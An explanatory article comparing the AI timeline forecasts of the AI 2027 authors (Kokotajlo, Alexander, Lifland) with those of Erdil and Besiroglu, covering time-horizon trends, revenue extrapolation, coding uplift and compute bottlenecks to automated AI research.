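# Kokotajlo's and Scott Alexander's replies to Erdil and Besiroglu on AI timelines

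## The two sides and how far apart they are

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, and they differ by decades. In April 2025, two groups set out opposing views. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman by about the end of 2027. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected AI to need until the 2040s to do every job that a person can do from a computer at home. Both groups think that AI will transform the world economy, but they disagree about how soon and about what has to happen first.

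### The people and the milestones

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024. When he resigned, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which put millions of dollars of his equity at risk, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He now directs the AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and previously wrote Slate Star Codex. Lifland is a forecaster who publishes AI timeline estimates alongside Kokotajlo's.

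Erdil and Besiroglu come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies what drives AI progress and how AI may affect the economy. Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022, as Fortune reported, and Erdil was a researcher there. In April 2025 they and a colleague, Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI models. Its declared goal is to automate the whole economy, which its founders expect to take a long time.

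The two sides' timelines differ partly because they forecast different events. Erdil usually forecasts the full automation of remote work, when AI can do essentially every job a person can do from a computer at home. The AI 2027 authors put most of their effort into forecasting an earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, which is an AI that does the coding work of AI research as well as the best engineers, but faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Since December 2025 they have used a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

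A superhuman coder in 2027 is compatible with full automation of remote work in 2045. AI 2027 expects full automation to follow the superhuman coder much sooner because of a software intelligence explosion, meaning runaway progress from AIs that improve AI software while the stock of chips stays nearly fixed. Erdil calls this a software-only singularity and thinks it unlikely.

The founders of Mechanize also use a stricter definition of automated software engineering. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, predict that AI will soon write the vast majority of lines of code. They add that a company could do without software engineers only once AI can take on nearly every responsibility a person has at a computer, including planning features, coordinating teams and working out what a vague customer wants. They therefore call software engineering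 "one of the first, yet also one of the last" white-collar jobs that AI will automate. The automated coder is a less demanding milestone, since a company might value AI above its engineers and still have plenty for them to do.

### The medians and how they moved

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The first direct comparison dates from November 2023, when Oliver Habryka brought together Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, for *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written dialogue. He asked all three when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time.

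| Date | Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Kokotajlo | AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 4 years (2027) |
| November 2023 | Cotra | the same | 13 years (2036) |
| November 2023 | Erdil | the same | 40 years (2063) |
| March 2025 | Erdil | AI can do any job that is possible remotely | 30 years (2055) |
| April 2025 | Erdil | AI can do "literally everything" remote | around 2045 |
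| April 2025 | Besiroglu | the same | about five years, or 20%, sooner |

Erdil's median in 2023 was long because he doubted the kind of model Kokotajlo and Cotra used, not because he had a rival one. They both estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative system and when companies would have that much. Erdil told them that if he fully accepted such a model, he would more or less agree with Cotra. But he gave only a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think the best of these models, by the researcher Tom Davidson, had captured all or most of what mattered. If it was wrong in important ways, he saw no other clear path to human-level AI, so he defaulted to the long timescales that suit a technology nobody has a concrete plan to build. He also thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for things to go wrong. Kokotajlo replied that the tendency of projects to overrun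 is not enough reason to halve the slope of a well-established trend. He did concede to Cotra that he had overestimated how single-mindedly AI companies would take the fastest route, a mistake he thought had put his forecast off by a few years.

By early 2025, Erdil had changed his views considerably. On an Epoch podcast, he and Barnett discussed how he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and, more importantly in his view, about AI companies' revenue. In 2023 he had expected the leading companies to need ten years to reach yearly revenues of $30 billion to $100 billion, and now he thought they would do it by 2028 or 2029. Barnett asked why, if every revision shortens the forecast, he didn't revise all the way at once. Erdil answered that he had not revised often enough to show a bias, and that the abilities he thought most valuable to the economy, such as carrying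 out a plan and adapting it as circumstances change, had improved far more slowly than mathematical ability.

That podcast came out on 28 March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, the series page. Less than three weeks later Erdil and Besiroglu appeared on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, who disclosed that he had invested in Mechanize, and there Erdil gave the date of 2045. The episode's title, Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), is thus about ten years more pessimistic than what Erdil said in it. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people across the board.)

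The headline date on the other side also differs from what the forecasters believed. AI 2027 depicts superhuman AI arriving in 2027, but Kokotajlo's own median for AGI when it was published was 2028. Another author placed the scenario at around the 20th percentile of their own forecast, meaning they saw roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving that fast or faster. Their median was in the early 2030s, some 10 to 15 years before Erdil's 2045. Kokotajlo's dates have since moved in both directions, including a shift in early 2026 that brought his median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid 2028.

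Neither Erdil nor Besiroglu seems to have published a new date in 2026, so the latest dates in their own words are from April 2025, when Erdil gave 2045 and Besiroglu gave roughly 2040. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the medians of fifteen forecasters up to April 2026 and lists these two last. Its author notes that timelines generally shortened between 2023 and 2025, with Besiroglu an exception, and that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 made it earlier. The chart uses a looser event, the automation of most purely cognitive labour, and its author admits that this definition is a stretch for some of the forecasters.

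### Erdil's case for twenty years

Erdil (2025) set out his reasoning in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, nine days after the Patel interview. He makes three objections to forecasts of a few years. First, he argues that no trend measurable today reaches full automation of remote work that quickly. Second, he argues that AIs that improve AI software could not set off runaway progress by themselves, because research also needs real-world data and computing power for experiments. Third, he expects AI agents to become slower and more expensive as they take on more of what people do. He bases this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills evolution honed over a long time are harder for machines than recent ones such as arithmetic.

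The figure of 20 years is based mainly on revenue. Erdil first estimates what AI would earn if it did all remote work. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. The United States accounts for about a quarter of world output, so he multiplies by four to get $30 trillion, then lowers this to $20 trillion because most countries have a smaller share of such jobs. Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. Revenue would have to grow 200-fold from there to reach $20 trillion. That is between seven and eight doublings, which would take seven or eight years at Nvidia's past growth rate.

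Erdil expects the growth rate to fall. From early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had been growing by roughly $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach the threshold. He considers that far too pessimistic and settles on a curve between linear growth and a constant growth rate, on which the rate falls by about 30% with every doubling. He cites as a precedent the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice more since 2000, after inflation.

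This calculation assumes that AI will earn roughly what the workers earn now. If AI did the same work at a tenth of the price, the threshold would drop to $2 trillion, and reaching it would take over three fewer doublings. Erdil answers that AI will not be cheap at first. He supposes that automating all remote work will take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it. As a rough marker, he uses the date when the world's AI chips overtake the world's brains in total computing power. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present pace, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 operations per second. That is around ten times his estimate for all human brains, at 10^15 each. This second method therefore gives about the same date as the first, but it depends on a figure for the brain's computing power that nobody knows well, and on AI software being about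 as efficient as the brain's.

He is less certain than the title of his essay suggests. He gives about a 30% chance to full automation of remote work within ten years, because that is what would happen if revenue kept growing as it has. He also gives about a 10% chance that the decade will include at least a few months of tenfold faster algorithmic progress without much growth in the stock of chips. He calls his own arguments against a software-only singularity "not very strong".

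Erdil and Besiroglu still expect AI to cause explosive growth eventually, with the economy doubling every year or two. Besiroglu told Patel that speaking of an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion": engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and the growth of cities. On this view, AI speeds up growth by working throughout the economy, and the proceeds pay for more chips, factories and data, which make better AI possible. A data centre full of simulated researchers cannot do this alone. Erdil and AI 2027 differ on the order of events. In AI 2027, AI automates its own research first and the rest of the economy afterwards, at a much faster pace. For Erdil, the acceleration begins only after AI has automated much of the economy, so it cannot make that automation happen sooner.

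Besiroglu gave Patel another argument for a long timeline. Over the previous decade, he said, AI had gained a major new ability about every three years, first mastering complex games, then language, then perhaps abstract reasoning and coding. During that time the computing power used to train the largest models grew by nine or ten factors of ten. He thinks several abilities are still missing, including staying coherent over very long tasks, and that computing power can grow by only three or four more factors of ten before its cost becomes a sizeable share of world output. The argument is suggestive, but it depends heavily on how one counts abilities, and Patel objected that language models may already be the hard part, with the rest comparatively easy to add.

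### Who has answered whom

Patel also interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander. That episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, came out on 3 April 2025, the day AI 2027 launched and two weeks before Erdil and Besiroglu's episode of 17 April, so it cannot be a reply to what they said there. It is still good evidence of how Kokotajlo and Alexander handle objections of this type, because Kokotajlo had known Erdil's general position since 2023 and Patel put many sceptical objections to his guests.

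Kokotajlo and Alexander also do not appear to have written a full-length rebuttal since. They and their colleagues do write such rebuttals. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers a pseudonymous blogger in depth. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did respond at length to Erdil and Besiroglu's interview, and in *You Better Mechanize* he strongly disagrees with many of their arguments, but he speaks only for himself. The AI 2027 side's case against Erdil is scattered across the 2023 dialogue, blog posts, comment threads, podcasts and later forecasting models. Parts of it come from Lifland and from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who is not an author of AI 2027.

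The two sides look further apart when compared by median dates than by probabilities. Erdil gave full automation of remote work about a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, while the AI 2027 author whose median fell in the early 2030s gave AGI at least even odds by then. The two milestones are not identical, but either probability is high enough to justify taking the possibility seriously. The two sides disagree more sharply about the mechanism. The same AI 2027 author gave about a one in five chance that events would move as fast as in the scenario, which depends on AI speeding up its own software research. Erdil gave such a burst only about a 10% chance of happening at any time in the next decade.

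Someone with a median of 5 years has reason to act differently from someone with a median of 20, however much their distributions overlap. If you expect 20 years, it is sensible to work on a law that takes a decade to pass and enforce, or to start a research programme that has to train its own researchers first. Either would be of little use if you expect five.

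## Why they expect automated coding within years

### Overruns and trends

Hofstadter's law is the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. In Habryka's 2023 dialogue, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how to adjust forecasts for it. Erdil would multiply a forecast by some factor, while Kokotajlo would add about three years. Kokotajlo thought the law mostly describes the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a plan will take. He thought this fallacy distorts forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, but not those that extend a measured trend.

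Kokotajlo arrived at his median of 2027 partly by imagining the steps to AGI. He said he could quite easily picture it arriving in 2025, two years away at the time, and he doubled that gap because things take longer than he expects. He was open to adding a few more years but found it very implausible that he should add 15.

Doubling Kokotajlo's four-year forecast gives eight years and adding three gives seven, so the choice of rule hardly matters. It matters more for a forecast like Cotra's 13 years, which becomes 26 under the first rule and 16 under the second. Kokotajlo's reply therefore supports her forecast better than his own, and he said himself that the shorter scenarios look more subject to the planning fallacy while the longer ones look more like extrapolated trends. To defend a date only a few years away, he needed a trend that measures progress towards it.

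In 2025, Erdil asked which trend people were extrapolating. He wrote that no benchmark measures how close AI is to automating remote work, and that extrapolating the trend in workers' share of the economy would give a timeline of a century or more. He suspected that people were extrapolating from how impressive AI seemed to them.

### Longer and longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, supplied a better candidate in March 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on software tasks and recorded which ones AI models could complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At a 50% success rate, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about twice as often since 2024.

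Lifland and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic built one of AI 2027's timeline models on this trend. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and assumed that it would at first double every 4.5 months. Lifland set the horizon that a superhuman coder would need at ten years of work, and Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. They added some time for such an AI to become fast and cheap, and shortened the whole timeline because they expected AI to speed up research along the way.

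The blogger titotal objected mainly to the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave substantial weight, 45% in Lifland's case, to the possibility that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first three doublings would take 4.5, about 4.1 and about 3.6 months. All the doublings together would take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, the first doubling time divided by the rate of shrinkage. The projected horizon would then be infinite, whether it began at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

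Assuming that doubling times shrink roughly halves the wait. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon must double a little over 16 times to grow from 15 minutes to ten years. That takes about six years if each doubling takes 4.5 months, but about three if doubling times shrink, even before AI speeds up any research. The choice of threshold also matters much less, because the gap between reaching Jurkovic's threshold and reaching Lifland's falls from more than two years to about eight months.

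In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 response, Lifland gave two reasons for expecting doublings of AI's time horizon to get easier. The first follows from the horizon's definition, which measures tasks by how long they take people. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no longest task, so its horizon is infinite. If a finite amount of computing power and better software can produce such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The second reason is that long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. Going from one minute to two mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly takes planning, breaking a job into parts and correcting mistakes. An AI that improves at these skills improves at many long tasks at once.

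The first argument implies that the curve must steepen eventually if AI is ever to surpass people at everything, but not that it steepens before AI reaches the superhuman coder milestone. Titotal also doubted that long tasks get relatively easier for language models, because the models learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for a week's job than for a year's. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his numbers implied, they suggested that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons. He still concluded that the 45% weight on faster-than-exponential growth had been too low.

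He answered the objection about nanoseconds by saying that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. How hard the next doubling is depends on how capable AI already is, so a much weaker AI should start with much slower doublings. This is a reasonable fix, but it means the model's user has to judge what the right doubling time is.

The authors admitted several mistakes, the largest of which was a bug in how they calculated AI's contribution to research speed. They assumed that AI was already making research about 1.1 times as fast and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the midpoint, they took the geometric mean of those figures, about 3.1. They had meant to take the geometric mean of the *extra* speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and add one back, which gives about 1.9. titotal ran the faulty version backwards and found that it also implied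 AI had slowed research down in the past. Fixing this bug alone pushed the median forecast for a superhuman coder back by nine months. The authors also conceded that they had argued poorly for faster-than-exponential growth, had not checked how well the model fitted past data, and had combined parts of their second model badly.

Lifland's median in the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the authors made every fix that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, plus a few of their own. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid each critic $500. They still rejected the charge that the model was bad, arguing that the alternative to an imperfect model is intuition alone and that they had never asked anyone to trust it completely.

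Counting from April 2025, the corrected median was 55 months away instead of 28. Doubling the original 28 months, as Erdil's rule might have suggested, would have come within a month of the corrected figure, and adding three years would have overshot it by nine months. The forecast moved later because of errors in a model rather than setbacks in a laboratory, but a forecaster has to allow for both. Extrapolating a trend doesn't protect a forecast from Hofstadter's law when the result depends so much on how the trend is fitted.

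The trend has held up well. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. If every doubling since April 2025 had taken 10% less time than the last, the doubling time would now be about 2.5 months, while under exponential growth it would still be 4.5 months. METR's figure falls in between, though the comparison is loose because the AI 2027 model used an 80% success rate rather than 50%.

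Time horizons are harder to relate to automated coding, because software engineers often have to work out what the task is and have no test to show when they have finished. Kokotajlo allowed for some of this gap between measured performance and real work. Commenting in early 2025 on the 2023 dialogue, he expected that by the end of 2025 AI would probably look able to automate AI research, with top benchmark scores and autonomously written papers that were mostly buggy and banal. He thought it might take two more years before AI could do the research reliably. By summer 2026, the AI Futures Project said it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. This concedes a good part of Erdil's objection, since Kokotajlo had found a real trend but still had to guess which point on it corresponds to automated coding.

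### What revenue growth implies

Erdil trusts revenue more than benchmarks, and his extrapolation of Nvidia's revenue gave seven or eight years before he allowed for a slowdown.

A commenter on his essay, probably Greenblatt, used the same method and got just over four years. The commenter started with the revenue of AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and tripling annually, and assumed that they would keep only a tenth of the value they create. They would then need revenue of $2 trillion a year, not Erdil's $20 trillion, when AI can do all remote work. That hundredfold increase would take log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years, which pointed to late 2029. If the companies kept all the value, reaching $20 trillion at the same growth rate would take about 6.3 years, so this assumption accounts for roughly two of the years between this estimate and Erdil's.

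The commenter also gave a reason to doubt Erdil's slowdown. Most companies' revenue growth slows as they run out of new customers for much the same product, but AI companies keep replacing their product with one that can do more, so their market keeps growing. Even so, the commenter put only about a 30% chance on revenue growing at least exponentially all the way to $2 trillion, and considered revenue a weak forecasting method. The commenter concluded that timelines under four years look quite plausible, but not that they are more likely than not. This still removes one of Erdil's main arguments, because revenue supports a long timeline only if one assumes a large slowdown or a high threshold.

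So far, the leading AI companies have not had this slowdown. Investor data in the essay *the tables have turned on ai sceptics* show that once fast-growing software companies pass $50 million in revenue, their growth rates typically drop by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Erdil assumed a slightly smaller drop, of 30%. But in 2025 OpenAI's revenue grew by 200–300% and Anthropic's by about 800%. In its April 2026 revision, the AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing tenfold a year into the $10 billion range.

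Erdil's 2023 forecast has fared worse. He expected leading AI companies to need until about 2033 to earn $30 billion a year. Reviewing the dialogue in early 2025, Greenblatt pointed out that OpenAI had earned $4 billion in 2024 and would earn around $30 billion in 2026 at the historical growth rate. If a company earning $10 billion a year in early 2026 tripled its revenue again by early 2027, it would reach $30 billion six years ahead of Erdil's date.

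This doesn't prove that revenue can keep growing at the same rate for another four years. In April 2025 Erdil calculated that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each chip as powerful as Nvidia's H100, and that this figure had not risen since the release of ChatGPT, so all the growth in revenue had come from adding chips. A company's revenue can grow faster than its supply of chips for a while if it moves some chips from research to serving customers or raises prices, but neither shows that its AI has become more capable. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its revenue forecast leaves out these factors, and tries to allow for them by assuming that revenue at the leading company now grows five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold.

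### How the forecasts moved

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced the AI 2027 timeline model with a new one, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo brought his median forecast for the automated coder forward to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

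Much of the April revision came from new data. Recent models had kept to the fast time-horizon trend, and METR's updated tests showed faster growth than its earlier ones. The forecasters had thought the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland 4.5. The demand for coding agents also impressed them. Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. And they gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting, publicly and privately, that AI would soon automate AI research.

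Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold in his revision. He had required an 80% time horizon of three years for an automated coder, but cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The change may well be right, but he didn't derive it from a trend.

METR's November figures are a rough check on Kokotajlo's date. Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes a little over six doublings. At 3.6 months each, that would take about 22 months, until September 2028. The date would be later because Kokotajlo's threshold requires an 80% success rate rather than 50%, but earlier if AI speeds up its own development. Keeping the old threshold of three years would add just under six months.

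### Extrapolating coding uplift

In summer 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the project prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 2 means that engineers work twice as fast as they would without AI. Uplift measures progress toward the milestone much more directly than a time horizon does, because an automated coder should provide a very large uplift almost by definition.

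The simple version of the calculation assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is *u* today and the extra speed doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months

uplift = 1 + (*u* − 1) × 2^(*t*/*D*).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the extra speed (the uplift minus 1). The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from summer 2026, this gives a date of spring 2028.

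The present uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour, and the uplift for coding alone is presumably higher. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026. The table shows how long it would take to reach an uplift of 20 from each of these figures, using Kokotajlo's doubling time and one twice as long.

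| Present uplift | Doublings needed | Months, doubling every 5 months | Months, doubling every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic survey) | 2.7 | 13 | 27 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 4.2 | 21 | 42 |
| 1.7 (Greenblatt) | 4.8 | 24 | 48 |
| 1.2 (METR, upper figure) | 6.6 | 33 | 66 |
| 1.04 (METR, lower figure) | 8.9 | 44 | 89 |

With Kokotajlo's doubling time, even the lowest estimate delays the automated coder by less than two years. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds only about three and a half months. The doubling time matters much more, but the evidence for it is weak and comes mainly from surveys at Anthropic, where reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, that is a doubling about every two months. The authors lengthen this to about three and a half months because the newest model was unusually good for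 its date, and Kokotajlo lengthens it again to five in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

The two surveys are not strictly comparable. The 1.25 was the median answer from a group chosen from Anthropic's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4 was a geometric mean. The starting figure is also so close to 1 that a small error in it greatly changes the estimated growth rate. If the true uplift at the start had been 1.5, the extra speed would have doubled one fewer time over the same seven months. The authors argue that employees' tendency to exaggerate affects the growth rate only if it gets worse, but it could easily get worse as enthusiasm for the tools spreads.

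Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave almost the same date. This agreement lends the date some support, but the same few people supplied the inputs for all three, including guesses about how much revenue or how long a time horizon would correspond to an automated coder. They acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured figures that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

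They also compare events with AI 2027, and in the summer they estimated that the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. But uplift was much further behind than the other measures, partly because they now think they had overestimated it at the scenario's starting point. Uplift is the measure closest to the milestone, so an average that includes benchmark scores and data centre spending probably makes the scenario look more accurate than it is.

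The summer update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier overall. Kokotajlo largely accepted the model's date, but moved it one month earlier because of the comparison with AI 2027. Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, moved it later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model, and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. In 2025 he had also chosen a later date for the superhuman coder, 2030, than the model's date of December 2028, and he thinks the later date has held up better. His adjustments are another use of Hofstadter's law, here applied to an extrapolated trend. Their colleague Brendan Halstead also thought the model was overconfident, and reduced its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

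All these forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The authors would expect the milestones somewhat later if they allowed for politics.

Alexander appears to have given odds in 2026 for a more demanding event, AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2027. This event is far closer to the full automation of remote work than to an automated coder, and Erdil gave the full automation of remote work about a 30% chance by 2035. Erdil could accept Kokotajlo's date for automated coding and still reject Alexander's odds, because he doubts that automating coding would make the rest of AI research go much faster.

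## Whether a shortage of compute would stop AI from speeding up AI research

Automated coders would give a company far more research labour, but for a while it would have about the same number of chips. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the shortage of chips to slow its research. AI 2027's dates for everything after the superhuman coder depend on this being wrong, or on the shortage mattering only once AI is far more capable than people.

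### The objection

Researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas for improving AI will work, and the computing power they have for this is called experiment compute. Extra researchers can design better experiments and waste fewer of them, but adding more people or AIs stops helping once they are using the chips about as well as anyone could. Easy discoveries also run out, so each advance tends to need more experiments than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would eventually slow down again.

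Erdil thinks most important algorithmic advances take a lot of compute to discover and are useless in small models. Estimates of software progress usually assume instead that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor for every model. If Erdil is right, past software progress depended on the growth of compute, and there is no reason to expect the same pace once compute stops growing.

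Besiroglu gave Patel some evidence that compute matters this much. Traditional software has improved by roughly 30% a year, close to the pace of hardware. AI software progress sped up in the deep learning era, at the same time as compute growth. Big advances also tend to come from companies with many chips rather than universities. Patel objected that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil answered that if research needs both compute and good people, a shortage of either can hold it back. That is a fair answer, but it also means Besiroglu's correlations cannot show how far good people could make up for missing compute.

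Erdil puts the chance of a tenfold burst of progress on nearly fixed compute at 10%, or about 50% if his arguments fail. If such a burst is nearly impossible when they hold, he must think they have about an 80% chance of holding. That is more confidence than he admits to when he calls them "not very strong".

### How much depends on replacing compute with labour

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can replace another, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research. Let *L* be research labour and *K* compute, both equal to 1 today. The speed of software progress is then

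speed = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with *K* fixed at 1 the speed cannot exceed (½)^(1/ρ). The table illustrates this and is not a forecast. The equal weights of ½ are an assumption.

| ρ | Speed with 30 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
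| −1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 4.1 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 4.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 5.5 | 32 | no limit |

Erdil doubts that a tenfold speed-up is possible. At ρ = −0.4 it is impossible, but at ρ = −0.2 a thousand times as much labour would achieve it. Thirty times as much labour gives fairly similar speeds for any ρ between −0.4 and 0, so researchers might not be able to tell which value is right from the early months of automated research.

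Epoch AI, where Erdil then worked, pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to −0.4. Other economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15. Forethought gives several reasons to expect a value closer to zero in AI research. The economic studies typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Long-run estimates tend to be closer to zero than short-run ones, perhaps because producers reorganise to use whatever is abundant, and fast AIs might reorganise in weeks.

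Forethought also expects that unlimited superhuman researchers could make progress at least ten times faster with today's chips, because they could stop failing experiments early, run smaller ones and optimise every piece of code. This argument comes close to assuming what Erdil doubts, and Forethought grants that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speedup. It settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. It then puts the chance of an explosion at 10–40%, meaning that software improvements within a year, with no new hardware, are worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. Even so, it is unsure whether it disagrees with Epoch AI's conclusion.

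### Kokotajlo's reply

In his 2023 dialogue, Habryka asked how faster engineers would help if most progress came from compute. Kokotajlo's impression was that about half of the progress came from better algorithms, and that plenty of easy improvements remained. He was then working on a capabilities team at OpenAI, and thought the work could go something like ten times faster with AI engineers who thought at ten times human speed. He later clarified that he meant only algorithmic progress, since the supply of chips would not speed up.

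Cotra agreed that better algorithms could bring large gains, but thought an AI that seemed to do an engineer's work would not at first deliver a full tenfold speed-up, because companies would need time to reorganize their work around it. The even split between algorithms and compute is also doubtful. In the same dialogue, Kokotajlo endorsed a comment that algorithmic progress had been significantly slower than the growth of compute.

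He said he would have changed his mind if AGI needed a model with something like 100 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), because fast AI engineers would then use up the easy improvements and stall until bigger computers arrived. He once took that possibility more seriously because he put more weight on comparisons with the size of the human brain. Erdil still uses the brain as a rough marker for the compute that AI will need, so their disagreement about bottlenecks is partly about that comparison.

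In his April 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Kokotajlo gave a more detailed answer. He estimated that superhuman coders would make algorithmic progress five times faster, but overall AI progress only about 2.5 times faster, because half of overall progress comes from compute. If compute kept growing at its usual rate, overall progress would be three times faster. Fully automating the research would make algorithmic progress 25 times faster.

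He accepted much of the objection. AI 2027 assumes massive diminishing returns to running more AI researchers in parallel. It also assumes that thinking faster stops helping much by the time AIs think roughly 90 times as fast as people. After that, progress depends on compute and on research taste, the skill of choosing the right experiments and learning from their results. His 25-fold speed-up therefore relies heavily on AIs with good taste getting much more out of the same chips.

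There is some evidence that this skill matters. Lifland and Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's best rather than its median. Forethought reports a median answer of six times. The survey was small and the answers were guesses, but they were about differences that researchers can see among their own colleagues.

Patel raised the related worry that AIs might need real-world data, which would not arrive any faster. Kokotajlo replied that an AI learning to do AI research mostly needs to see the results of its experiments, which run inside the data centre. Those results help an AI get better at AI research, but help less with learning other jobs.

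### Alexander's small gains

Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, calls the objection "directionally correct" but says that intelligence can still speed up research in many small ways when compute is fixed. He thinks that even if adding researchers no longer helps, making the same researchers think faster must help somewhat. The AI 2027 team also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and no extra compute, and most said somewhat faster. Alexander argues that these small boosts compound and produce superintelligence in about a year.

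The weakest step is the assumption that improvements compound. Each round has to speed up the next by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. Besiroglu told Patel that even if research needed only cognitive effort, existing estimates would leave it unclear whether progress would accelerate or just stay exponential. Fixed compute makes acceleration harder still. At ρ = −0.2, the first thirtyfold increase in labour makes progress about four times faster, but another increase of about thirtyfold multiplies that speed by only 2.5.

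Patel described another of Kokotajlo's survey questions, which gives a larger effect. Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their compute, and they said about a third as much. He chose a thirtieth because he supposed AIs would work 30 times as fast as people, so they would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own work. If they make a third of the usual progress in each of those hours but work 30 times as many, research goes ten times faster.

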